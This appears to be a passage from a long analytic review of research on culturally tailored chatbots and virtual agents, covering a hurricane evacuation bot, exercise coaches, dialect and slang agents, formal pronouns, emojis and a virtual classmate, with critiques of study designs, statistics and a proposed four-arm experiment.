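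Cues act through mental shortcuts. A label that identifies a system as a machine can trigger what Sundar calls the machine heuristic, in which people apply their stereotypes of machines and expect the system to be accurate but cold. The same cue can therefore both help and hurt. *From Affordance Cues to Satisfaction*, a study in progress of people who use ChatGPT at work, starts from the similar idea that a cue about what the system can do may suggest competence to users but also raise worries about rigid judgment.

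In the hurricane bot, a name like Luis Garcia is a cue that can affect the user before any advice arrives. Asking who lives in the house and changing the evacuation plan to suit them would be an action. Cues and actions don't correspond exactly to surface and deep tailoring. A sentence about family unity in the opening message has deep content, but the user may take it only as a sign that the bot is friendly to people like them. Switching to Spanish on request is surface tailoring for a bilingual user, but it also responds to something the user did.

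The action route also has drawbacks. Sundar warns that a system that asks too many questions loses the convenience people wanted from it. A bot that needs to learn about a household's religion, relatives and worries before recommending a shelter could easily ask too many, particularly in a seven-minute chat.

### Why the effect may have been small

Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap between the tailoring they intended and the tailoring users perceived. They used similar system prompts for both groups, so the tailoring lacked nuance. The lack of nuance may have triggered stereotypes. They also emphasised surface tailoring more than deep tailoring, and Huang and Shen's cancer meta-analysis had found deep tailoring more effective.

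All three explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test any of them. The reported questionnaire measures don't cover whether users felt stereotyped, and no group received a bot with more deep content. The third explanation also relies on Huang and Shen's comparison, which is weak because it was not randomised.

The researchers suggest that future bots use separate prompts for each group. A bot for Black communities might include faith-based messages, community solidarity and historical context, and one for Hispanic communities might emphasise family values and collectivism. This would make the content deeper by their definition, but it might not reduce the risk of stereotyping. A Hispanic man who lives alone, for example, could find repeated mentions of family more presumptuous than the wrong slang.

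The team has also proposed more practical changes, such as identifying historically Black churches as trusted evacuation centres, addressing immigration worries about seeking shelter, and planning evacuations for large extended families. These look more promising because they start from a reason someone might not act. A person who is afraid to enter a shelter needs accurate information about what will happen there, which praise for their heritage does not provide.

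The bot would have struggled to give that answer because it had no up-to-date local data, such as which nearby shelters were open. It sometimes told people to visit official websites instead. The lack of local data may be a fourth reason for the small effect, since it is hard to make advice fit a community without knowing what is available there.

Credibility averaged 5.92 out of 7 across the whole sample, so there was little room for improvement. The bot was also presented as a government agency's, and Zhao and colleagues note that systemic racism has left many Black Americans distrustful of such agencies. A familiar name doesn't address that history, and some users might reasonably wonder why the agency chose it.

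### White participants and the generic version

Zhao and colleagues gave White participants only the generic bot because they thought disaster information already addresses mainly the majority's needs and perspectives, and so fits White people's cultural background. That observation is reasonable. If agencies write with White residents in mind, "generic" advice is already tailored to them, and calling it neutral hides this.

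The published averages offer some indirect support. Perceived tailoring averaged 3.66 in the full sample. If that figure includes White participants, as the stated sample size implies, their average works out at about 3.85. White participants would then have found the generic bot more relevant to their community than Black and Hispanic participants did (3.38), and tailoring would have closed about three-quarters of the gap. This is probably the most encouraging reading of the experiment, but it depends on a calculation that Zhao and colleagues did not make and assumes that different groups used the scale in the same way.

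Still, leaving White participants out of the tailored conditions makes it impossible to tell whether the tailored content worked because it fitted a culture or because it was better content. Many White families would also like an evacuation plan that keeps the grandparents with the children. If such a plan helped everyone equally, it should be part of the standard advice.

It also treats White Floridians as having one culture that needs no description, though a retired couple from Ohio and a Pentecostal family in the Panhandle may have quite different ideas about whom to trust in a storm. Zhao makes the same assumption in her summary, where a bot for Hispanic users emphasises family and collectivism, and the bot for other groups "can focus more on delivering general disaster information".

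The categories for minority groups are nearly as broad. Zhao and colleagues name Haitian Americans as a community that future prompts should address specifically. In this experiment, a Haitian American would probably have chosen "Black" and received a bot tailored to Black Floridians in general, with no bilingual support. For someone more comfortable in Haitian Creole than in English, the lack of Creole would matter more than any cue the bot adapted.

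Zhao told Lananna that some alerts and disaster information during Hurricane Helene had no Spanish version, despite North Carolina's thriving Hispanic communities. The experiment has little bearing on that gap, because it mostly tested Spanish as an extra for people who could already follow a chat that began in English, including one who replied, "English is fine."

### Later studies

The hurricane experiment appears to have no published replication, and related work from 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle the questions it left open. An article for Columbia University's State of the Planet describes a "culturally tailored" disaster chatbot for people aged 12 to 24, but the chatbot is a proposed framework and the researchers have not tested the tailoring. *Exploring Culturally Informed AI Assistants* (2025) compares ChatBlackGPT with ordinary ChatGPT. This comparison has the same difficulty as Zhao's,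 because the two products can differ in many ways at once.

*AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans but fails* (2025) comes closer to a useful design. Participants from the United States and Latin America had 10 to 15 rounds of conversation with one of three bots. Two of the bots led a deliberation, but only one of them was aligned with a culture. The third was stubborn and offered no cultural background. Participants from either region could get any of the three bots, so the Americans were not treated as the default baseline.

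Intercultural empathy rose among the Americans but not among the Latin Americans. Empathy is a different outcome from trust, so this finding can't confirm or refute the hurricane result. But the difference is a reason to analyse groups separately, which Zhao and colleagues couldn't do because they had too few Black and Hispanic participants.

### A four-arm experiment

To separate the two kinds of cue, researchers could switch each one on and off independently. That gives four versions of the bot. Here is how they might answer a Hispanic woman who has said that she lives near her parents and her sister, and that the family decides such things together (the wording is invented):

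| Version | Introduction | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | "Hello, I'm the county's assistant." | Check your evacuation zone tonight, choose a shelter and pack medicine and documents. |
| Surface only | "Hola, I'm Luis." | The same advice |
| Deep only | "Hello, I'm the county's assistant." | Check everyone's zone tonight, call your parents and sister to agree on one shelter, and decide who will drive whom. |
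| Both | "Hola, I'm Luis." | The same family plan |

The effect of deep tailoring is the average difference between the versions with the family plan and those without it. The effect of surface tailoring is the average difference between the versions with Luis and those with the county's assistant. If the family plan adds more when Luis gives it than when the assistant does, the two kinds of tailoring work better together.

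These comparisons would test Nass's theory against Resnicow's. Nass's theory predicts that Luis will raise trust even with the standard advice, while Resnicow's predicts that the family plan will change people's behavior more than Luis will. If the plan helps only when it comes from Luis, that would suggest designers need both.

The advice should be equally long and specific in all four versions, which might mean adding a step to the standard advice, such as one about pets. The deep content should come from interviews about what stops people in that community from preparing, and community members should check it before the trial. Researchers should also score surface and deep cues separately in the transcripts, because a language model prompted to mention family may add Spanish endearments unprompted.

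The trial should also include White participants, with the same family plan in some versions of the chatbot. If the plan helps them as much as it helps Hispanic participants, it is good advice, but its benefit isn't specific to a culture.

Such a trial would need more people than the 293 Black and Hispanic participants in Zhao's experiment, a sample that gives researchers an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of about d = 0.33. Detecting an effect of 0.24, the average in the cancer messages, would take about 545 people. Testing whether surface and deep tailoring strengthen each other by that amount would take about 2,200. Researchers would need these numbers in each group they wanted to analyse separately.

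The study should measure what people do to prepare. At the end of the chat, the bot could offer links for looking up an evacuation zone and joining the county's alert system, and the researchers could record who used them. Two weeks later, they could ask participants for a photograph of their emergency kit.

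## Exercise coaches that vary appearance, language and argument separately

The hurricane chatbot combined its cultural cues. Two earlier experiments, from 2010 and 2020, tried to test some of these cues separately. Timothy Bickmore of Northeastern University co-wrote both studies, which used virtual agents, animated characters that talk with the user on a screen, to encourage people to exercise. The agents predate today's language-model chatbots and followed scripts, which made them less flexible than a chatbot but gave the researchers control over every sentence.

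### Raveena and Angela

Murali, Shamekhi and colleagues (2020) recruited 40 adults for the later experiment, reported in *Argumentation is More Important than Appearance for Designing Culturally Tailored Virtual Agents*. The participants were born in India, had moved to the United States at 16 or older, and were 25 years old on average. Each talked for 20 minutes with a coach, either Raveena, an Indian woman with an Indian accent, or Angela, an American woman with an American accent.

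The researchers varied the coach's arguments independently. The Indian arguments appealed to family and friends and suggested exercising in groups. In one line, the coach promised "better opportunities to take care of family going forward". The American arguments were about personal benefits, for example that exercise "can help you look better". Some participants therefore met Raveena talking about looks, and others met Angela talking about family. For an Indian participant, Angela with American arguments is the untailored coach, so the design matches the four-arm experiment suggested for the hurricane bot.

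Murali and colleagues measured satisfaction with the coach after the conversation. They measured self-efficacy (a person's confidence that they can exercise) and decisional balance (how a person weighs the benefits of exercise against the drawbacks) both before and after it. They treat decisional balance as a measure of attitude.

| Outcome | Result | F(1, 36) | p | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
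| Satisfaction | Higher with Indian arguments, whichever coach gave them | 4.767 | .036 | 0.7 |
| Self-efficacy | Rose more when appearance and arguments matched | 36.8 | < .001 | 1.9 |
| Attitude to exercise | Improved most when both were Indian | 4.329 | .045 | 0.7 |

F compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. The last column is calculated from F, assuming ten people per version, so each test compares 20 people with 20 others and the gap is √(F/10). For satisfaction, the gap is between Indian and American arguments. For the other two outcomes, it is between coaches whose appearance and arguments matched and coaches whose didn't.

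### Did the argument matter more than the appearance?

The title's claim depends mostly on satisfaction, where the arguments had an effect across both coaches. Because the sample was so small, the 95% interval for that effect runs from roughly 0.05 to 1.3 standard deviations, so the true effect could be trivial or very large. An analysis of this kind also produces three tests per outcome, or nine in all. If nothing had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one came out significant.

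The other two results are interactions, meaning that the effect of the arguments depended on the coach's appearance. An interaction can't show that one factor matters more than the other, because it treats them alike. Write RI for the average score with Raveena and Indian arguments, AI for Angela with Indian arguments, and RA and AA for the same two coaches with American arguments. The interaction is

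(RI − RA) − (AI − AA),

which is how much more the Indian arguments helped when they came from Raveena. Rearranged, the same number is

(RI − AI) − (RA − AA),

which is how much more Raveena's appearance helped when she used Indian arguments. Someone could use the attitude result to write a paper about the importance of appearance.

A direct test would compare the sizes of the main effects of appearance and argument. In a balanced design, the difference between them equals AI − RA, which compares about ten people who heard family arguments from Angela with about ten who heard personal arguments from Raveena. Murali and colleagues don't report this comparison. Even if appearance had made no difference to satisfaction, the result would have been t ≈ 1.5, with p ≈ .13. The experiment was therefore too small to establish the title's claim, though the claim may well be right.

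They also go too far in their discussion when they conclude that appearance "did not have any impact" on attitudes. This is hard to reconcile with the interaction, in which the best result required both an Indian appearance and Indian arguments. Their advice against changing appearance alone is better supported. But changing the argument alone also produced a mismatched coach, and mismatched coaches did worse on self-efficacy.

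As in the hurricane experiment, nobody outside the group heard the tailored version, so the satisfaction result may not be due to culture either. Many Americans might also think that looking after their family is a better reason to exercise than looking good. Murali and colleagues planned to test Americans next.

### When the cues agree

The most striking result in the experiment is the self-efficacy gap of 1.9 standard deviations, which followed a single 20-minute conversation. That is about eight times the average effect in Huang and Shen's review of cancer messages. Very large effects found in small experiments usually shrink when researchers repeat the experiments.

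This result also differs from the others because it concerns whether a coach's cues fit each other. Angela with American arguments counts as consistent even if neither suits the user. If the effect is real, a designer could get some of the benefit by making a chatbot coherent, without any cultural tailoring. The effect would also suggest that a familiar name may do harm in a tailored chatbot if the advice sounds as if it came from someone else.

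Appearance and argument could interact through the listener's own values. In *Cultural Frame-Switching using Accented Spoken Language by a Virtual Character*, Dehghani, Khooshabeh and colleagues asked 52 Americans and 14 Iranian-Americans to read a story about a student who visits a classmate's family and leaves before dinner. Participants then summarised it to a virtual agent and answered questions about the story. The agent had the same face for everyone but spoke English with either an American or an Iranian accent.

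The accent alone made the face look more Middle Eastern to participants and also seemed to affect their judgment of the story. Iranian-Americans who heard the Iranian accent thought it less appropriate for the guest to leave, which is closer to Iranian norms of hospitality. The difference narrowly missed significance (p = .051, one-tailed), and 14 people is a very small group. Still, if an accent can bring one set of values to mind, a surface cue could make a deep argument more persuasive. Raveena's accent might have done this for her lines about family, but its effect can't be separated from that of her face because the two always appeared together.

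### Katherine and Catalina

For the earlier experiment, reported in *The Impact of Linguistic and Cultural Congruity on Persuasion by Conversational Agents*, Yin, Bickmore and Cortés (2010) recruited 43 people fluent in English and Spanish. About two-thirds were Latinos born in Latin America, and the rest were Anglo-Americans who had spent at least two months there. Each participant talked to an agent in either their first or their second language, and the agent represented either their own culture or the other one.

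To measure persuasion, the researchers had participants rank ten statements about exercise by importance before and after the conversation. The agent argued that some of the benefits, such as lower stress, were important and that some of the drawbacks, such as uncomfortable clothes, weren't. Participants counted as more persuaded the further the benefits moved up their list and the drawbacks moved down.

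Language had no effect on persuasion. As Yin and colleagues point out, everyone in the experiment spoke both languages well, so it tested language as a matter of style rather than as a way to help people understand the agent. In a separate pilot study, the same team's agent counselled Latino adults for three months in whichever language they preferred. These adults exercised more than a control group that had no agent and received no counselling, so the study can't isolate the effect of language.

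Yet language strongly affected how participants perceived the agent's culture. In interviews, many mentioned it as a sign of her culture, more than her skin colour, home or gestures. One Latino man who had met the Latina agent in English said he would call her "more Americanized". The ratings were less clear. Both the character (F = 18.1) and the language (F = 13.06) affected how Latina the agent seemed. Language also affected how American she seemed (F = 6.98), but the character had no significant effect on that rating (F = 1.05).

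The same man then added that she could be like him, since he was Hispanic and spoke English. His remark complicates the idea of consistency, because a designer may see an English-speaking Latina as a mix of two cultures, while a bilingual immigrant may find her the most familiar person in the experiment. Murali's participants had also moved between countries, and some probably know an Indian woman in Boston who exercises to look good.

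### What the cultural condition contained

Yin's experiment varied language separately but changed the agents' other cultural features together. The Anglo agent, Katherine, stood in an Anglo-looking home and talked about her birth in New Hampshire and changing her major at university. Catalina stood in a Latino-looking home and talked about her parents, her sister and a recent visit to her mother. Each agent walked on to music from her culture, and the camera showed Catalina close up more often because earlier research had found that Latinos stand closer together when they talk with family and friends.

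The coaches' arguments also differed. Katherine suggested that a user who was too busy to exercise could get off the bus a stop early. Catalina suggested exercising with family or friends, which would also give the user time with them. This is deep tailoring by the rough test of whether the advice changes. But Catalina's advice was combined with her music, home and life story, so any effect she had could come from any of them.

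Dehghani and colleagues criticise how Yin's team drew the two women. They describe Catalina as "visibly busty", in a coloured room with a Frida Kahlo painting, while Katherine had a plain white room and a college banner. In their view, Yin's team treated their own American culture as the default and exaggerated the other.

Some Latino participants also found Catalina foreign. Several thought she came from the Caribbean, and one said that his own people were "a little more reserved". Yin and colleagues conclude that designers should not treat "Latino" as a single culture. Their own method risked doing this, because they had 11 Latino and 8 Anglo-American students rank six characters and picked the one that seemed most Latino, which is likely to favor a stereotype.

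### Quick cues and careful thought

The agent's culture did have an effect in Yin's experiment, but the effect depended on the user. Yin and colleagues explained this with the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion that Petty and Cacioppo (1986) set out in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. Elaboration is how carefully someone thinks about the information relevant to an issue. People who are willing and able to think carefully judge a message mainly by its arguments, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. When people are less willing or able to do so, they rely more on simple cues, such as whether the speaker is attractive or an expert, which is the peripheral route. According to the theory, attitudes formed by the central route last longer and predict behaviour better.

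Yin and colleagues split their participants at the median score on a questionnaire measuring need for cognition, which is how inclined a person is to think things through. Participants low in need for cognition trusted the agent from their own culture more and were more persuaded by her, while those high in it were more persuaded by the agent from the other culture. The interaction between need for cognition and the agent's culture was significant for both persuasion (F = 5.537, p = .024) and trust (F = 4.583, p = .039). The team also tested whether trust explained the persuasion and found no evidence that it did.

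The theory explains the first half of the pattern. People who rely on cues have a reason to believe a message when the speaker is from their own group. The second half is harder to explain, because careful thinkers should pay less attention to the speaker's culture and have no obvious reason to prefer the outsider. Yin and colleagues suggest that a feeling of rapport can make a speaker less persuasive on topics that call for careful thought. Alternatively, the other culture's arguments may have been newer to the careful thinkers. Nobody has tested either explanation with these agents.

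In Petty and Cacioppo's theory, the same feature can serve as an argument, act as a cue or change how hard people think, so surface tailoring can't be equated with the peripheral route or deep tailoring with the central one. Suppose Catalina recommends a walk with your sister. If you have been meaning to see your sister, that is a good argument for going. If you are half listening, you may only take the word "sister" as a sign that Catalina is like you. It may also make you start listening, which resembles the salience that Resnicow expected from deep structure. Designers can decide how deep the content goes, but they have much less control over how users process it.

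The groups are again small. Two languages, two kinds of agent and two levels of need for cognition make eight groups of about five people each. Research on the theory's best-known prediction, that the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones is larger among people high in need for cognition, gives some idea of how many people such a test needs. FORRT's replication database entry *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* lists an attempt with 2,365 participants that did not reliably find this interaction. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) did find it among 1,219 people, but the effect (f² = 0.025) was much smaller than in the original study.

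An experiment needs about 315 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. With 43 people, the chance is about one in six. Yin's interaction is a different one and could be larger, but small experiments that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate its size.

If the split is real, averages can mislead researchers, because a cultural cue that appeals to half the users and puts off the other half will seem to have no effect. Such a split could in principle explain the near-zero correlations in the hurricane experiment.

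### Is an argument from a national average deep?

Murali and colleagues based their arguments on the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who used surveys of IBM employees to compare national cultures. He scored countries on dimensions such as individualism versus collectivism, which is roughly whether people put themselves or their group first. India scores as more collectivist than the United States, so the Indian arguments were about family.

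Those arguments appeal to a value, so they count as deep under the definition Zhao and colleagues used for the hurricane bot. Resnicow's stricter definition would require that concern for family affect whether Indian immigrants exercise, but Murali and colleagues worked from the theory and left in-depth interviews for later. The advice itself changed only in part, because exercising in a group is a new recommendation, while being able to care for your family is a new reason to follow the old one.

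A country's average is also an unreliable guide to any one person. If, hypothetically, the average Indian were half a standard deviation more collectivist than the average American, a randomly chosen Indian would be more collectivist than a randomly chosen American about 64% of the time. An agent that always assumed the Indian was more collectivist would be wrong in more than a third of such pairs. People who emigrate may be even less typical of their home country. Kreuter avoided this problem in the magazines by measuring each woman's collectivism before appealing to it.

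Choosing an argument based on a country's reputation can also backfire. Ozono, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Bias Strategies and Appearance Shape Avatar Preferences?*, showed people from Japan, Germany, Russia and Egypt short videos about eating vegetables before the rest of a meal. Earlier research suggested that appeals to conformity can work well in Japan, so one version mentioned that 70% of health-conscious young people already ate this way. That version unexpectedly reduced willingness to try the diet among the 58 Japanese participants, many of whom said they distrusted doing something because everyone else does. Most of them were students and most already knew about the diet, so the result may not hold for Japan in general, but it shows that an argument chosen to suit a country can fail with a particular group from that country.

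In a second experiment, the team asked 66 people which of 12 avatars they would accept health advice from. Only the Japanese participants gave the highest rating to an avatar of their own ethnicity. Germans and Egyptians preferred an Asian man, and Russians preferred an Arab man whose beard made him look older. All four favourites wore lab coats, and participants in every country preferred avatars in lab coats to those in T-shirts. The national rankings are very weak evidence, since only 11 participants were German. The preference for lab coats is more consistent, and it suggests that looking qualified may matter more for health advice than looking familiar.

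Yin and colleagues mention an alternative to Hofstede, which is "deeper knowledge of the norms and practices" of the culture. Bickmore's group later tried this in *Community-Based Cultural Tailoring of Virtual Agents* (O'Leary, Stowell and colleagues, 2020), asking members of predominantly Black churches in Boston to rewrite a health agent's dialogue. The members supplied information that a national average doesn't contain. They added prayers, blessings and 16 different passages from the Bible, but left 49 of the agent's 71 lines secular. They also warned that a newcomer to the church might find a lot of scripture intimidating, and suggested that the agent ask users how much they wanted.

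Six churchgoers then talked to a spiritual agent and a secular one, and all six preferred to continue with the spiritual one. This is weak evidence of an effect. The spiritual agent also spoke as a fellow church member with personal experience of the problem, while the secular agent gave the same advice as plain suggestions. In *Motivating Health Behavior Change with a Storytelling Virtual Agent*, Yun, Volonte and Bickmore (2022) found that two different storytelling agents both raised people's confidence about healthy eating more than an agent that told no stories. Some of the spiritual agent's appeal could therefore have come from its personal stories.

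### Evidence from current chatbots

Nobody appears to have repeated Murali's or Yin's experiment with a language-model chatbot. Researchers have tested some of the pieces.

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, come closest to testing a surface cue with the arguments held constant. They had 403 American adults debate a chatbot introduced as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's opinion. Attitudes moved by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no detectable difference to the shift. Participants started out with less trust in the Chinese bot's good intentions and integrity (d = 0.26), but not in its competence.

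This result supports the idea that arguments have more effect than appearance, in a sample ten times the size of Murali's. It also shows that lower trust need not mean less persuasion, since the bot that people trusted less persuaded them just as well. But labelling a bot as coming from a rival country is very different from cultural tailoring. Neither bot changed its arguments, and the topics, government surveillance and social media, don't require knowledge of anyone's traditions.

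Tailoring messages to users has had mixed results. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals written by people and by language models. Appeals tailored to the reader's demographic group raised more than generic ones in only one study, perhaps because the human writers in that study were addressing their own group. Appeals tailored to the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both studies. A chatbot that guesses a user's culture wrong, as Catalina did with some Latinos, may therefore do worse than one that doesn't guess.

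Need for cognition still seems to matter. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with a language model that sometimes argued for the wrong answer. Those who scored high on need for cognition resisted persuasion best. The model had no cultural identity, so the experiment did not test whether they would also prefer a cultural outsider.

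Yin and Murali measured trust, attitudes and satisfaction, but not whether participants exercised. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, give a reason to measure behavior too. In a study of 407 participants, they varied whether an assistant framed its message around the user's interests and background, and whether it was warm. People who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded and relied on it more, but neither framing nor warmth affected persuasion or reliance through trust. The cues that changed how persuaded people were had no detectable effect on whether they relied on the assistant.

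## Chatbots that speak a group's slang or dialect

Designers can easily add slang to a chatbot with a line in the system prompt, without changing its advice. The hurricane chatbot mixed slang with names, family values and other cues. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) tested slang separately in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, with 498 Black Americans who speak African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ people who use Queer slang.

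African American English and queer slang are both sociolects, or ways of speaking associated with a social group. African American English has its own grammar and pronunciation. Queer slang is closer to standard American English and consists mainly of words and phrases. It has borrowed a lot from African American English.

Each participant interacted with two agents, one that used standard English and one that used the participant's own sociolect. Comparing each person's responses to the two controls for many differences between people, such as how much they trust AI in general.

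### How accepting a suggestion measures reliance

Participants watched a short video of people passing basketballs or of a card trick, then answered ten questions about details that most viewers miss, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, the agent offered only the start of an answer, such as "Fa sho, I feel like it's...". The participant could use the agent's response or choose "I'll figure it out myself". Participants then repeated the task with the other video and the other agent.

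According to the instructions, participants would gain points if they relied on the agent and it was right, and lose points if it was wrong. Figuring out the answer themselves earned nothing either way. If a gain and a loss are the same size, participants should accept a suggestion whenever they think the agent is more likely to be right than wrong. Reliance is the share of the ten suggestions that a participant accepted.

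The agent never gave its answer, so participants could judge it only by its wording. This isolates the effect of wording unusually well, because a plausible answer couldn't win people over, but it also means nobody can tell whether relying on the agent was wise. The researchers never counted the points, so the stakes were imaginary. Accepting suggestions was the only way to score, which probably helps explain why participants accepted about 70% of them from either agent.

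### What the two groups did

These results leave out 180 people who didn't recognise that the agent was using the intended sociolect.

| Outcome | African American English speakers (399) | Queer slang users (406) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, standard English | 72.0% | 71.2% |
| Suggestions accepted, sociolect | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| Difference in reliance | d = 0.12, p = .033 | d = 0.08, p = .085 |
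| Trust | Higher for standard English (d = 0.19) | No significant difference (d = 0.03) |
| Satisfaction | Higher for standard English (d = 0.20) | No significant difference (d = 0.07) |
| Frustration | Lower with standard English (d = 0.22) | Lower with standard English (d = 0.25) |
| Social presence | No significant difference (d = 0.06) | Higher for Queer slang (d = 0.23) |
| Preferred the standard agent | 70% | 50% |

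In their abstract, Basoah and colleagues write that both groups relied more on the standard agent, but the difference among Queer slang users wasn't significant. The difference among speakers of African American English was significant but small, about a third of a question out of ten, with a 95% interval (calculated from the p-value) from almost zero to about 0.7.

The two groups' reliance is very similar. A rough calculation from the published figures gives p ≈ .6 for the difference between their reliance gaps, so the experiment offers no good evidence that dialect affected one group's reliance more than the other's. The groups do seem to differ in trust, social presence and, most clearly, preference.

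When asked which agent they preferred, 70% of people chose the one that did not use African American English, but their behavior hardly differed between the two. A designer who relied only on stated preferences would therefore overestimate how much the dialect affected what people did. Trust also had a limited connection with reliance. The correlation between them ranged from 0.26 to 0.39 across the groups and agents, so trust accounted for at most about 16% of the variation in reliance.

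### Why familiarity did not become trust

In the theory that Nass and colleagues began, a familiar cue creates social presence, which can lead to trust. Neither group's results fully followed this pattern. Queer slang users felt more social presence from the agent that used their slang, but they didn't trust it more. Speakers of African American English didn't feel significantly more social presence from the agent that used their dialect.

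Participants' comments help to explain this. Some found the sociolect agents familiar. "Her answers felt more like me talking," one speaker of African American English wrote, and a Queer slang user enjoyed "being called diva". Others thought the familiar words came from the wrong speaker. One participant said the African American English agent "sounds like a joke and not natural" because it wasn't an actual Black person, although it had never claimed to be one. A Queer slang user thought the Queer slang agent was "making a mockery" of LGBT people.

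Speakers of African American English preferred the standard agent, and most of them may simply have wanted a clear, businesslike answer to a question about a watch. Basoah and colleagues counted 78 comments from this group that described the standard agent as easy to understand and 58 that mentioned its formality. Only 17 called the sociolect agent unnatural, and seven called it disrespectful. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the group preferred the standard agent mainly because the sociolect agent couldn't use their dialect naturally or respectfully.

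Social history may help explain this preference. One participant thought the standard agent sounded intelligent and the other didn't seem to "know how to speak proper English". Linguists regard African American English as a valid and consistent dialect, but many of its speakers were told the opposite at school. Basoah and colleagues also point out that people are used to technology that speaks standard English. In this group, 78% used language models at least weekly, so a chatbot that said "fa sho" would have surprised even people who say it every day.

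The way the researchers produced the dialect may also have hurt it. They had GPT-4 translate standard phrases into African American English, guided by real examples, and kept a phrase if at least four of five checkers thought it sounded most like that dialect. But a phrase can be recognisable even if few people would say it to a stranger who has asked about a card trick.

The translations also changed more than the dialect. The suggestion for the first question began "I'm wit it, think it's..." in African American English and "I'd be happy to help you with that, I believe it's..." in standard English. The standard version politely offers help, while the African American English version sounds more offhand and perhaps less sure. Some participants who preferred the standard agent mentioned its willingness to help or its confidence. Participants may therefore have trusted the sociolect agent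 less partly because it sounded less polite.

### Why the groups differed

Basoah and colleagues suggest that the two groups differed because people learn the two ways of speaking differently. Many people grow up speaking African American English with their families, while most people who use Queer slang pick it up later. Someone who has spoken a dialect since childhood may notice mistakes more easily and feel more strongly about who is entitled to use it. Queer slang also varies a lot with speakers' age, so its users may be more used to hearing versions that differ slightly from their own.

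The comments don't fit this explanation perfectly. If a sense of intrusion drove the rejection, speakers of African American English should have complained of disrespect more often than Queer slang users, who liked their agent better. They did so in seven comments, compared with 26 for Queer slang users. But the researchers coded the two sets of comments separately, so the counts are only roughly comparable.

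Another possible explanation is the wording of the scripts. The Queer slang version changed only the greeting, so "Well done, I would say it's..." became "Work it, diva! I would say it's...", and the words that expressed confidence stayed the same. The African American English version changed those words too. The Queer slang agent could therefore seem more playful without sounding less certain, which might be why it gained social presence and lost no trust.

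The chatbot also frustrated participants. GPT-4 had written its lines while imitating RuPaul and other celebrities known for their Queer slang, and every suggestion contained some. One participant said, "Even people who use LGBTQ slang don't talk like that constantly." Nobody tested using less slang, such as a single "diva" at the start of a conversation, which might have kept most of the fun.

### Formal pronouns and emojis

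Designers can leave slang out of an English chatbot, but in French or German they usually have to choose between a formal and an informal word for "you". Ollier, Nißen and von Wangenheim (2022), in *The Terms of "You(s)"*, tested this choice with 284 people in Switzerland. Participants clicked through the opening of a conversation with Mia, a prototype health chatbot from an insurance company. Within each language, the only difference was whether Mia used the informal word ("tu" in French, "du" in German) or the formal one ("vous" or "Sie").

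When asked, French speakers leaned towards the formal "vous" and German speakers towards the informal "du". Ollier and colleagues had expected each group to rate the chatbot higher when it used that pronoun, but people's preferences didn't predict their ratings. Across eleven ratings, including trust and social presence, the pronoun had no overall effect (p = .52), and its effect didn't depend on language alone (p = .89).

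The effect instead depended on language, age and gender together (p = .005). Among German-speaking men whom Mia addressed as "du", trust fell by 0.048 points for each additional year of age. On a seven-point scale, a man of 65 would trust her about 1.9 points less than a man of 25 (95% interval roughly 0.4 to 3.4). When she used "Sie", trust barely changed with age. In French, "tu" did better with younger women and older men, and "vous" did better with older women and younger men.

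The French pattern is hard to explain, and the experiment had only about 35 people for each combination of pronoun, language and gender. The model also included 15 effects, so a complicated one could have appeared by chance. The German pattern is more believable because earlier research found that some older German speakers take an uninvited "du" as an insult. If the German pattern is real, "Sie" is the safer choice for a health chatbot that doesn't know the user's age, even though German speakers on average say they prefer "du".

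Emojis can also make a chatbot seem warmer, though they don't belong to any one group. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots in mental Health*, studied how people in the United States and China respond to emojis in chatbot replies. According to Petrova (2026), in *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use*, 394 Americans and 401 Chinese participants read a conversation between ChatGPT and someone asking about their mental health. The researchers varied whether the replies contained emojis, whether the person shared painful feelings or asked practical questions, and whether the conversation went beyond a single exchange.

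Americans rated the information as worse when it came with emojis. When the person had shared painful feelings, emojis also made Americans less willing to use the service themselves. Chinese readers' ratings didn't change with emojis or with anything else the researchers varied.

This doesn't show that Chinese users are indifferent to emojis. Their ratings were often already at the top of the scale, which left no room to show an improvement. The Chinese transcripts were also translations of ChatGPT's English replies, because its own Chinese replies were longer. This made the two sets comparable, but participants in China didn't see how the chatbot normally writes in Chinese. All the participants were reading someone else's conversation, which is very different from asking for help themselves.

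Longer conversations raised the Americans' ratings on every measure. Someone who has described a panic attack probably cares more about whether the chatbot can follow up than about the smiley at the end. In the hurricane experiment, too, an informal tone made the bot friendlier without clearly making it more credible.

### Alex, a classmate who speaks African American English

The best evidence for dialect comes from children. Since the 2000s, Justine Cassell and her colleagues have developed virtual classmates for pupils who speak African American English. The current one, Alex, does science activities with third-graders (about eight or nine years old) and chats with them in between. According to the project's web page, *Alex*, the character looks ambiguous in gender and ethnicity. Its speech and gestures follow those of African American children aged eight to ten, whom the team observed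 in schools and community centres.

In *Investigating the Impact of Designing and Implementing Culturally Aligned Technological Systems*, Finkelstein studied children who spoke African American English. They heard the same example of scientific reasoning in either their own dialect or standard English, then reasoned aloud themselves. The quality of their reasoning was two standard deviations higher when the example was in African American English. If the scores followed a normal curve, the average child who heard African American English would have done better than about 98% of those who heard standard English.

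An effect this large calls for caution, as does the self-efficacy result in Murali's exercise study. But this effect is in the opposite direction from the one Basoah found, and several differences between the experiments could explain why.

Basoah's participants were adults, and 71% of the African American English speakers had at least a bachelor's degree. They have had years of practice with standard English and have firm ideas about how a computer should talk, both of which an eight-year-old may lack.

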